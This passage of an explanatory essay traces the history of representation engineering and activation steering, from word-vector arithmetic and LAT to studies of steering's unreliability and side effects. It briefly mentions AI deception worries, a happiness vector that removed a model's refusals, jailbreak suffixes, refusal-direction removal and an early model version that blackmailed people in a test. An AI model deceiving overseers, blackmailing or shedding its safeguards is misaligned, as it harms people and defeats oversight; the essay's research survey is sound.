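(Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor.) The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a model with one weight and loss $w^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ run from $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. For loss $w^4$, the range is $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/4. The second model is effectively simpler, because more of its settings work nearly as well as the best one. The second derivative, the usual measure of flatness, is zero at the minimum of both $w^4$ and $w^6$, but the learning coefficient is 1/4 for the first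 and 1/6 for the second.

The theory explains why anyone should care about this exponent. Statisticians compare models using a quantity called free energy, a term borrowed from statistical physics. For $n$ training examples with average loss $L_n$, Watanabe proved that it is approximately

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes complexity. To estimate $\lambda$ in a real network, researchers sample weights near $w^*$ and calculate

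$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the sampling strays. Someone without the theory might think of nudging the weights to see how fast the loss rises. That person would have no reason to set $\beta$ to $1/\log n$, or to treat the answer as an exponent.

Researchers would have to change the formula for the learning coefficient if Watanabe's theorems were wrong, but the formula for the difference of means would stay the same even if Anderson and Gell-Mann were wrong about complex systems. Having a derivation does not make a method more useful, though. Researchers cannot use the learning coefficient to determine whether a chatbot is lying, and they need further approximations to estimate it in a large network.

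### Derived, suggested or compatible

A method is derived from a theory if the theory determines what researchers should calculate, as Watanabe's does. A theory suggests a method if it gives researchers a reason to try it but leaves the details open. A method is merely compatible with a theory if the theory gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. None of the main parts of representation engineering is derived from the complex-systems premises.

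| Part of the method | Relation to the premises | What settles the details |
|---|---|---|
| Studying whole activations instead of single neurons | Suggested | The analogy with neuroscience, and experiments |
| Intervening on representations to control behavior | Suggested | Experiments |
| Looking for laws that connect concepts | Suggested | The definition of each concept |
| Representing a concept as a straight line | Compatible | The design of language models, and experiments |
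| Choosing honesty, power and other human traits | Compatible | Safety concerns and everyday language |
| Using contrast pairs | Compatible | Ordinary experimental control |
| PCA, the difference of means and LoRRA | Compatible | Statistics, convenience and test results |

Researchers who wanted a method that followed more closely from the premises could start without naming any concepts. They would search for the smallest set of variables that predicts a model's later behavior about as well as its full activations do, allowing those variables to be curves or clusters as well as lines. Only then would they check whether any of the variables corresponded to honesty. This search would require far more computation than LAT, and it might find variables that nobody has a word for.

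## Would the methods have arisen without complex-systems thinking?

When Zou and colleagues named representation engineering in October 2023, researchers had already spent ten years finding directions for concepts. Several groups had already used directions to change what a language model wrote. Their stated reasons were mostly practical, such as controlling the text or getting truthful answers.

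### Earlier methods and their purposes

| Date | Method | What researchers did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Word-vector arithmetic | Added and subtracted word vectors to solve analogies | Better representations of words |
| From 2015 | Directions in image generators | Moved along a direction to make a generated face smile | Understanding and controlling generated images |
| 2016 | Linear probes | Trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations | Finding out what information each layer holds |
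| 2018 | Concept activation vectors | Found a direction for a concept from example images | Explaining a network's decisions in everyday terms |
| May 2022 | Extracted steering vectors | Searched for a vector that makes a model write a chosen sentence | Controlling generated text |
| December 2022 | Contrast-Consistent Search | Looked for a direction along which opposite answers get opposite truth values | Learning what a model knows when its output may be false |
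| May 2023 | Activation addition | Subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another and added the result to a third | Controlling models and drawing out hidden abilities |
| June 2023 | Inference-time intervention | Shifted selected attention heads along directions for truth | More truthful answers |
| July 2023 | Sycophancy steering | Averaged the differences over many contrast pairs | Less flattery and more honesty |

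Nobody needed a theory of complex systems to have any of these aims.

The work on word vectors soon led to a method very close to LAT. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to measure and reduce gender bias in word vectors. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted each pair's midpoint from both words' vectors, and used PCA to find the main direction in what remained. An occupation's position along this direction showed how strongly its vector was associated with one gender. They then projected the direction out of words that should be neutral. The paper therefore already combined contrast pairs, PCA, reading and projection, although it applied them to fixed word vectors rather than the activations of a running model.

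Kim and colleagues came closer to steering in 2018 with concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to separate an image network's activations for striped pictures from its activations for other pictures, and took the direction $v$ that pointed toward the striped side. They then calculated

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

where $h(a)$ is the network's score for a label such as "zebra" and the gradient $\nabla h(a)$ lists how fast that score rises with each number in the activation $a$. If the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and $v$ is $(1, 0)$, then $S$ is 3, so a step of 0.1 toward stripes should raise the zebra score by about 0.3. This is a prediction of what a small steering experiment would find.

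Other parts of these methods came from research on language. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to push a model's activations toward a topic or tone while it wrote. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues projected out a direction that a probe had found and measured how much worse the model did. Zou and colleagues later called this a termination experiment. Without changing a model's weights, Subramani and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to find a vector that made the model write a particular sentence almost word for word, but they had to run a new search for each sentence. They also changed the sentiment of sentences by doing arithmetic on these vectors.

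Burns and colleagues, who developed Contrast-Consistent Search, had a motive from AI safety. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and people may be unable to check what a more capable model tells them. The researchers therefore looked for truth in the activations without using labels. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, and trained a probe to assign the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The loss was

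$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second discourages the probe from giving both answers 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Zou and colleagues also studied models that give wrong answers despite representing the right ones internally. They report that LAT beat the probe by a wide margin on common benchmarks with DeBERTa, an older Microsoft model.

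### Activation addition and its contemporaries

Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, came to steering through his team's work in January 2023 on a network that guides a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. The team computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as it ran, the mouse largely stopped seeking the cheese.

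This was the first approach they had tried, on the first network they had looked at. Turner immediately wrote down a 60% chance that a similar technique could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered the figure to 35% in early March, after several other vectors had failed in the mazes. Five days later he raised it to 65% because of new results and related work he had learned of. His confidence rose and fell with the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general theory guided the project.

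The team posted its results for language models in May. The paper that followed, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), describes activation addition as a method that needs only two prompts and no training. One of the team's vectors was the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate". A version of GPT-2 normally completed "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

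They also made a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% of the unsteered texts.

Their stated motive was to draw out abilities that prompts cannot reach. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the abilities needed to write eloquent mathematics, but because nobody in its training data wrote that way, an accurate imitator would treat such text as very unlikely whatever the prompt. Adding activations might switch on eloquence and mathematical skill together. This argument is about what training rewards and would apply equally well to a network that was not a complex system.

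Turner and colleagues write that Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention independently. Li's group wanted to make a model's outputs match the knowledge it seems to contain. They trained probes on individual attention heads to separate true statements from false ones, then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. Their method needed dozens of examples and steered at every token, whereas activation addition could work with two prompts and steered at only some tokens.

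Nina Rimsky's work on sycophancy in July used many contrast pairs instead of one. It grew into *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner. They averaged the differences over pairs of examples for each behavior. This method, the difference of means, came directly from activation addition and later became the standard recipe.

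### How the 2023 paper describes its predecessors

Zou and colleagues say they "identify and characterize" an emerging area, which implies that others were already working in it. Their review of earlier research covers word vectors, image generators, probes, concept directions, Contrast-Consistent Search, inference-time intervention and activation addition. They describe their own methods as improvements on this work.

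In the introduction, however, they write that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning." The two statements are compatible if the second means only that nobody in machine learning had set out the Hopfieldian view as a research program and defended it against the study of circuits. But the second statement is wrong as a description of what researchers were doing. Kim and colleagues had analyzed networks in terms of directions across a whole layer in 2018, and everyone who added a steering vector was working with a pattern across many units.

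Machine learning had an old theory of this kind. In a distributed representation, which Geoffrey Hinton wrote about in 1984, each concept is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Zou and colleagues cite that work when they criticize methods that examine one neuron at a time. A researcher could therefore find a reason to study whole patterns of activity without turning to neuroscience or the physics of complex systems.

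Later histories of the field usually begin with Turner's group. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, an online guide, credits the group as the first to extract concept vectors from a language model's activations and use them to steer the model. It calls the paper by Zou and colleagues a "seminal follow-up".

### The dispute over credit

The two groups had argued in public about originality five months before the 2023 paper came out. When Turner's team posted its results in May, Hendrycks commented, under the name Dan H, that the post needed a more thorough account of earlier research. He particularly meant task arithmetic, a method from December 2022. Its developers fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, then added or subtracted the difference to strengthen or weaken the model's skill at that task.

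Turner replied that Hendrycks had misread the post, partly because of its confusing formatting, and that it cited 14 related works. He also considered the methods very different. Task arithmetic changes weights and requires fine-tuning, while activation addition requires only a pass through the model for each prompt. Hendrycks agreed that activation addition was more efficient but asked whether it gave up some performance, and said that academic reviewers would expect a direct comparison.

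Another machine learning researcher agreed with Hendrycks on the main point. He saw the methods as variations on one idea, whether they changed weights or activations, applied to language or vision, or used averaging or training. He thought Turner's team had adapted well-explored ideas to a purpose they cared about, and that readers might wrongly think the whole approach was new. Turner thanked him and said the criticism would improve the paper.

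After October, the complaints about credit came from Turner's side instead. In a later version of their paper, Turner and colleagues note that representation engineering "also followed our work", and add that the two groups steered different models on different tasks. In 2024 Turner wrote that researchers were giving too little credit to the maze and GPT-2 experiments. Zou and colleagues had acknowledged this earlier work. They cite four of the blog posts and the August paper, and they tested a variant of activation addition against their own methods. But they give activation addition one sentence in their review, and in their introduction they present their approach as coming from neuroscience.

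Zou and Hendrycks later made a similar complaint. In 2024 another team posted evidence that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Zou objected that the 2023 paper contained very similar experiments and that the post did not mention them. The team replied that it had read the relevant section carefully and concluded that its findings were distinct. A researcher who had published on steering refusal also thought the post was new in several ways, including how completely it removed refusal with little damage to the model's other abilities. One member of the team then agreed that the earlier work was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks said this would settle the matter if the citation was fair.

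The participants mostly agreed about the dates but disagreed about how different two methods must be to count as separate discoveries, and nobody has an exact test for that.

In May 2023, Hendrycks pointed out that the people who developed task arithmetic were not motivated by catastrophic risks from AI, and asked what their work implied about whether relevant research required that motive. The same reasoning applies to complex-systems thinking. If people without that outlook had already found much the same technique, the outlook was not needed to find it.

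### Machine ethics as a rival origin

The May exchange also shows that Hendrycks knew about activation addition well before the 2023 paper appeared, so the paper as a whole was not an independent discovery. But the part of the method that reads representations has an earlier source in his own circle.

In 2020 Hendrycks and others released ETHICS, a collection of everyday scenarios that test whether language models understand moral concepts. In the part on wellbeing, the model has to choose the more pleasant of two scenarios. A typical pair describes two new toothbrushes, one with soft bristles and one that hurts the buyer's gums.

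In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked whether models learn the concept of human wellbeing without special training. Hendrycks advised the project, and the team ran its experiments in the winter of 2022–23, before OpenAI released GPT-4. They put the scenarios into prompt templates, recorded the list of numbers a model produced for each text, and applied PCA. When they used a single direction, they needed labels only to decide which end was pleasant.

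With one of OpenAI's models, the first direction from PCA correctly identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older Google model, after training on the whole dataset. Comparing two scenarios within a prompt worked better than judging each separately, as the researchers had expected. In the earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, the best results were 73.7% for comparing scenarios and 68.4% for judging them separately.

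This method is almost the same as LAT. It uses a template, contrast pairs and PCA, and makes the same limited use of labels. The researchers credited Bolukbasi and colleagues and a separate group that had found a "moral dimension" in BERT, and said that work by Burns and colleagues inspired the contrast pairs. They chose PCA because it was simpler than Contrast-Consistent Search and worked about as well. They did not mention complex systems when explaining where their ideas came from.

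Hendrycks's interest in complex systems could still have influenced the project informally. He and Thomas Woodside had published their post on the subject in 2022, before these experiments, and the team thanks Woodside for joining related discussions. But the researchers had a simpler explanation for each choice.

The control half of the method can also be traced to earlier work. In the summer of 2023, researchers mentored by Hendrycks used the same wellbeing data to compare ways of finding a direction. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* lists Contrast-Consistent Search, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, inference-time intervention and the sycophancy work as their starting points. Their tests, which included steering, became the 2023 paper's comparison of five directions for pleasantness.

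The paper's appendix on existential risk makes the link to machine ethics explicit. In it, Zou and colleagues recall an old worry that AI systems would be unable to understand human values. For example, an AI told to cure cancer might give many people the disease to get more experimental subjects. They write that ETHICS showed models had a reasonable grasp of many moral concepts, and that later work, including MACHIAVELLI, showed researchers could make AI agents behave more ethically.

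By then, they continue, many people had begun to worry instead that an AI might only pretend to be good. Nobody can rule this out by watching an AI behave well. They present their work on honesty as the next step, because it gives some influence over whether a model lies. They also say they want to change an AI's "psychology", so that developers build systems with compassionate empathy rather than "psychopathic" ones.

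This history explains the contents of the paper much better than complexity theory does. Someone who had spent three years on morality, pleasure and power in text would naturally look for directions that represent them. The risk experiment is the part of the paper that best fits the search for higher-level laws, but the history accounts for it too, because the appendix gives it a practical use. If investigators could read an AI's own estimates of probability and harm, they could tell whether it had acted recklessly.

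### What the framing may have changed

The name is the clearest change. Turner's group called the field activation engineering, after what they modified. Hendrycks, writing as Dan H, later explained that "representation" was meant to cover weights as well as activations, because some of the best methods, such as LoRRA, change the weights. Zou has said that probes also count as a representation engineering technique, and that LAT, which often needs no labels, is more than ordinary probing. The shared name let researchers see probing, steering and some kinds of fine-tuning as parts of the same field.

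*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* is skeptical of the Representation Engineering paper's empirical contribution, arguing that linear probes, a very well-known technique, would probably have worked about as well for reading a model. But it counts the framework as a contribution, along with the paper's combination of reading and control, which lets researchers use steering to check a reading. Bolukbasi and colleagues had combined the two for word vectors, but most researchers who trained probes on language models did not also steer with them.

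The framing probably also encouraged breadth. Li's group concentrated on truth, and Turner's mainly on sentiment, toxic language and topic. Zou and colleagues covered a much wider range of concepts, and even looked for a direction for dogs. If representations are the right level for studying a whole network, it makes sense to try many kinds of concept. But a team of 21 people that wanted to launch a new field would have had reason to try many kinds whatever its philosophy.

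The goal of safety is harder to credit to the complex-systems framing. Burns and colleagues already had that goal, and in early 2023 Turner hoped that something like the cheese vector might one day remove deception from sophisticated models.

Training on representations was a larger step. Engineers had already been training small networks to imitate the internal activations of larger ones since 2014. But LoRRA fine-tuned a model toward activations that a contrast pair had shifted, which none of the steering methods from the first half of 2023 did. Members of the same group later took this approach further. In 2024, some of them published an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous subjects so that it can no longer use its knowledge of them. The same year, Zou and others introduced circuit breakers, which train a model so that its activations are disrupted when it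 starts to produce something harmful. In 2025, researchers working on value editing trained a model to adopt the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

In his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou presents representation engineering and circuit breakers as a single top-down program. The framing therefore continued to shape how the group explained its work. It may also have shaped which experiments they ran, but this is less certain, because a team with a successful training method has an obvious reason to try it on the next problem anyway.

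### What simultaneous discovery can prove

When several people find the same thing at about the same time, it is tempting to conclude that none of them was essential. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose three groups each have an independent 50% chance of discovering a technique in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

If one group disappears, the chance falls only to 75%. Each group matters, but its absence would usually mean that the work was published later or by someone else.

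The calculation is about groups, but the question here is about an idea. Independent discoveries show that an earlier idea was unnecessary only if at least one of the discoverers did without it. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, so biology could have reached the theory with only one of them. But each said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had helped him reach it. If Malthus had never written the essay, both discoveries might have come later.

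Some steering methods evidently arose without complex-systems thinking. Turner's group and Li's group reached similar methods within a few weeks of each other, and neither gave complex systems as a reason. Both worked at a time when probes and vector arithmetic were familiar and capable models whose activations anyone could record were becoming widely available. The success of ChatGPT had also made many people want to control such models. None of this required complexity theory, so steering would almost certainly have appeared in 2023 without it.

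The case for LAT is nearly as strong. The wellbeing study included most of the procedure months earlier and explained its choices without appealing to complexity. However, Hendrycks was involved in both projects and already held the complex-systems view, which weakens the case slightly. A paper's stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of what motivated the work. Scientists often leave out the general beliefs that made a project seem worth doing, and sometimes include a philosophy they adopted afterward.

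Simultaneous discovery is much less informative about the larger program, because only one group in 2023 combined reading, steering and fine-tuning in one paper and applied them to so many traits. The complex-systems view could have mattered here by discouraging work on circuits. Hendrycks had been warning against reductionism since 2022, and a group that expected the study of circuits to fail would have had more people free to work on something else.

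Still, without complexity theory, the same researchers would have had their datasets and their worry about deceptive AI. They could also have built on activation addition, which was public by May. They would probably still have written a paper applying steering to honesty and power-seeking, perhaps with a narrower range of concepts and without the criticism of circuit-based interpretability. It is less clear whether they would have developed LoRRA. It had no close rival at the time, but they said they developed it because computing contrast vectors during every answer was too slow.

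## How reliable is steering, and did the premises predict its failures?

Adding a concept vector to a model's activations usually changes its behavior in the intended way on average. But on some inputs the vector may do nothing or have the opposite effect, and it may also change behavior that the average doesn't measure. Someone who regards neural networks as complex systems might expect both problems.

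### Warning signs in 2023

Zou and colleagues cautioned that a direction that reads a concept well may not control it. In their comparison of five methods, logistic regression read pleasantness best but hardly steered the model. They concluded that a reading method deserves more trust if it also gives control.

Extraction was also somewhat unstable, even outside the few runs in which PCA picked up a superficial feature. When the researchers extracted a truth direction for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat 15 times, using different science questions each time, its accuracy on TruthfulQA averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A single run could easily have given 45% or 54%.

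Some vectors also had side effects. The same model normally refused every request in a set of harmful instructions, but it complied with all of them after the researchers added the vector for happiness. They presented this as a finding about mood and compliance, but a developer who only wanted a cheerful chatbot would have accidentally removed its safeguards.

Another experiment tested whether steering could make Vicuna-13B refuse harmful requests even when an attacker added a string of nonsense designed to defeat its safeguards. Adding a harmfulness vector raised refusals under this attack from 16% to 81%. But without an attack, the share of harmless requests the model followed fell from 94% to 86%. Sign-dependent addition, which pushes harmful and harmless requests apart, did slightly better, with 83% of harmful requests refused under attack and 88% of harmless ones followed without it.

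### Inputs that respond backwards

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how much the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. The researchers applied the difference of means to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each question had one answer that showed the target behavior and one that did not. They measured how strongly the model preferred the first answer at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended.

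Suppose raising the strength from −1 to 1 increases the preference from 1 to 3 on one question but reduces it from 3 to 2 on another. The slopes are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25. A researcher who reported only the average would call the vector a success, although it had the opposite of the intended effect on one of the two questions. Tan and colleagues found several datasets on which almost half the inputs had negative slopes.

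Some but not all of the variation had a trivial source, the letter that labeled the target answer. Many vectors worked better with one letter than the other, even though the researchers had balanced the training examples so that the target answer was A as often as B. For corrigibility, steering was more effective when the corrigible answer was B.

Behaviors that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts also tended to work with new ones, but less so if the new prompt had already changed the model's behavior. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not normally do.

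*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, examined whether training activations can predict unreliable steering. Using 36 similar datasets and the same Llama model, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences within contrast pairs pointed the same way. If two pairs differ by $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, the steering vector is their average, $(2, 0)$, and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the pairs differ by $(2, 6)$ and $(2, -6)$, the steering vector is still $(2, 0)$, but the similarity is only 0.32, so it describes neither pair well.

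Steering worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector, so overlap between them was the other warning sign. Researchers can check for both signs before generating any steered text. Braun also compared seven styles of training prompt and found that they gave different directions but similar performance, so better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. He suspects that a single straight line is too simple to represent many behaviors.

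The Othello example shows how this could happen. A piece's color is the product $c = m \times t$, where $m$ stands for whose piece it is and $t$ for whose turn it is. Adding 1 to $m$ changes $c$ by $t$, which is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. So a vector meant to make pieces blacker by raising $m$ would make them whiter on White's turns.

### Vectors that work in reverse

Torop and colleagues found that some vectors detect a concept well but consistently suppress it when added. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on corrigibility, wealth-seeking, truthfulness, refusal and myopia (a preference for immediate rewards). They steered one attention head at a time, at more than 40 strengths, using only heads whose vectors detected the concept well. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected three vectors that worked in reverse and three that worked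 normally.

One vector in the Qwen model detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it the researchers added, the less the model favored wealth-seeking answers. They picked the strongest cases, so their 45 examples show that such vectors exist in all three models, but not how common they are.

A thermostat can behave in the same way. Its sensor gives a high reading when the room is warm, but warming the sensor with a match makes the room colder, because the heating switches off. An attention head might similarly detect a concept as part of a mechanism that suppresses it. Torop and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they found that adding an inverted vector usually lowered the readings for the concept in later heads, as if the concept were absent, while adding a normal vector usually raised them. Using the sign of this response, measured before the model wrote anything,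 they correctly classified 81% of the vectors.

Torop and colleagues corrected inference-time intervention, which pushes all the attention heads that best detect a concept toward it, by reversing the push for heads that showed an inverted response. This gave better results in 27 of 30 experiments, with improvements of between 0.9% and 138%. All three exceptions involved the Qwen model. Some of steering's apparent weakness therefore came from pushing in the wrong direction, which researchers can fix without abandoning steering vectors.

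### Steering compared with prompting

Anyone who can steer a model can also just tell it what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and gave the trainable methods at most 144 examples per concept. While a model answered ordinary instructions, they steered it toward the concept. Another model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), addressing the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

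$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any grade is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores zero. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. The table shows average scores and how well each method detected the concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
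| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was excellent at detection but very poor at steering, as logistic regression had been in the 2023 result. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks and came closer to matching prompting. Prompting's score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for the difference of means stayed at 0.24.

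The low score for LAT is partly due to how Wu and colleagues implemented it. They paired activations at random and left out the template that asks the model about the concept, even though using that template had made a large difference in 2023. Many of the 500 concepts are also about particular words or topics, which favors prompting because a model can easily follow an instruction to mention, for example, a bridge. Honesty is harder to get through instructions, and on TruthfulQA, steering had helped where telling the model to be truthful had not.

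The gap also depends on what counts as steering. Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it learns changes to a model's activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as steering.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. They measured how well each method got the models to express a concept, and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attacks. Some newer steering methods produced stronger expression of concepts than prompting did, but all of these caused more side effects overall. Methods that learn a vector by training generally offered a better balance than those that calculate one directly from activations, such as LAT and the difference of means.

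Stronger steering usually produced more of the intended concept but also did more damage to the answers. When the researchers switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, steering often remained effective, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A developer who tested only for the intended behavior would have missed this decline in quality.

These comparisons all use models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. There is less evidence from larger models, and it is less consistent. Steering toward "calm" stopped an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from blackmailing anyone but made little difference to Gemma 4 31B. It also made Claude more sycophantic, so steering can have side effects in larger models too.

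### Mapping the side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behavior affects others. The researchers listed 67 behaviors, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, and calculated a difference-of-means vector for each in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The vectors reliably changed the intended behavior for 52 of the 67 in both Gemma models and 47 in the Qwen model. The researchers then generated about 128,000 responses per model and had another model grade every response on all 67 behaviors.

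Steering one behavior had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. On average, each steering vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. In the smallest model, steering toward initiative changed 36. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

Steering can have good or bad side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 measurements of side effects, mostly on safety-related behavior, across three models and five steering methods. Of these, 515 showed harmful changes, 343 showed beneficial changes and 132 showed no change. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, making up 84.3% of the sum of the squared changes.

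The side effects that Ong and colleagues measured had a surprisingly simple structure. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation. The side effects had about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the data. Steering often makes a model say more or less, which changes many other judgments about its answers. But response length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

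Steering the smallest model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Researchers often try to predict side effects by checking whether two vectors point in similar directions, but similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict opposite effects. At best, it explained 23% of the variation. A vector that is not very similar to the refusal direction may still weaken refusal.

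Opposite effects might look like a sign of great complexity, but a very simple system can produce them. Suppose two behaviors start out as the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the later layers multiply every activation by

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding $(1, 0)$ then produces a change of $(1, 1)$, which raises both behaviors. Adding $(0, 1)$ produces $(-1, 1)$, which raises the second and lowers the first. The original directions are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero and does not predict either side effect, though someone who knew $J$ could predict both exactly.

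Ong and colleagues forecast side effects in a similar way. They used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects later layers, then used linear probes to estimate which behaviors the change would increase or reduce. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects they flagged.

### What the complex-systems view predicts

Steinhardt's 2023 essay gives the clearest reason to expect problems with steering. He argues that simple attempts to control complex systems tend to have unintended consequences. For example, highways built to relieve congestion can attract so many new drivers that traffic gets worse, and a predator brought into a park to control an invasive species can eat the native animals too. One cause is feedback, which can make a system resist a change or respond out of proportion to it. Another is that the behavior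 of the whole is hard to predict from its parts.

In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues warned of diffuse and unexpected effects only from bottom-up control. Steinhardt, however, wrote that neither top-down nor bottom-up intervention could easily direct a system's emergent goals. People who accept the complex-systems view can therefore disagree about whether steering should work.

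Steinhardt's argument about interacting parts applies to steering better than his argument about adaptation does. In his highway example, drivers change their habits when a new road opens, but a steered model's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn to counteract the vector. Steinhardt also wrote that resistance to change was not yet common in neural networks. The closest equivalent in steering occurs within a single pass through the model, when later layers compensate for a change at an earlier one. The text a model generates under steering also becomes part of its input, which can amplify the vector's effect.

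### Do the failures support the premises?

One argument that the premises predicted steering's failures is that steering has side effects. The five premises imply that researchers cannot safely treat one part of a complex system as separate from the rest. Simple steering treats concepts this way, and Ong and colleagues found that changing one concept typically changes dozens of others. Zou and colleagues had warned about such diffuse effects, but here the effects come from the kind of intervention they recommended. The inverted vectors also fit the premises, because what a head detects need not match its effect on the rest of the network.

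On this view, the results count against adding a fixed vector, but not against top-down control in general. Prompting is arguably more top-down, because an instruction to be concise leaves the model to work out what concision requires in each case, whereas a fixed vector applies the same push to every input. Prompting's better balance of benefits and side effects therefore somewhat supports the premise about control. But prompting is also easier to attack, and the harmfulness vector helped Vicuna when its ordinary safeguards failed.

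Other steering results suggest that language models are fairly orderly, which counts against the premises. If a network were as tangled as the premises suggest, a vector calculated from a few dozen examples should rarely have a predictable effect, but Ong and colleagues could steer at least 70% of their behaviors in every model. They also found that the effects were nearly proportional to steering strength, and that a handful of patterns accounted for most of the side effects. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviors were hard to steer in both of their models, which came from different companies.

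A complexity theorist could reply that large-scale order, like that of a hurricane, is part of what makes a system complex, and that a few patterns summarizing hundreds of side effects are the kind of large-scale variables that researchers who accept the premises should look for. The reply is fair, but it makes the premises harder to test. Their supporters can explain steering's imperfect results by saying that complex systems are hard to control, but if steering had worked perfectly, they could have said that researchers had found the right level of description.

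We therefore learn more from the results about fixed vectors than about complexity. The prediction that an intervention will have some unintended effects is correct but weak. Doctors expect a new drug to have side effects and test for them without first deciding whether the body is a complex system. A stronger prediction would specify which behaviors a vector will disturb, or on which inputs it will have the opposite of its intended effect.

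Nobody appears to have used the premises to predict steering's failures. Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 post does not discuss steering vectors, and Steinhardt's warning is about complex systems in general. Zou and colleagues did foresee some specific problems, such as the limits of a vector that doesn't change with the input, but they based these warnings on how the method works, which required no theory of complex systems.

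## Is it still an alternative to circuit-level research?

By late 2026, many researchers who trace circuits were also using concept directions, and others had traced circuits to find out how steering works. The two approaches still have different aims, but the sharp contrast that Zou and colleagues drew between them in 2023 was already partly out of date, and it no longer describes how the field works.

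### From neurons to features

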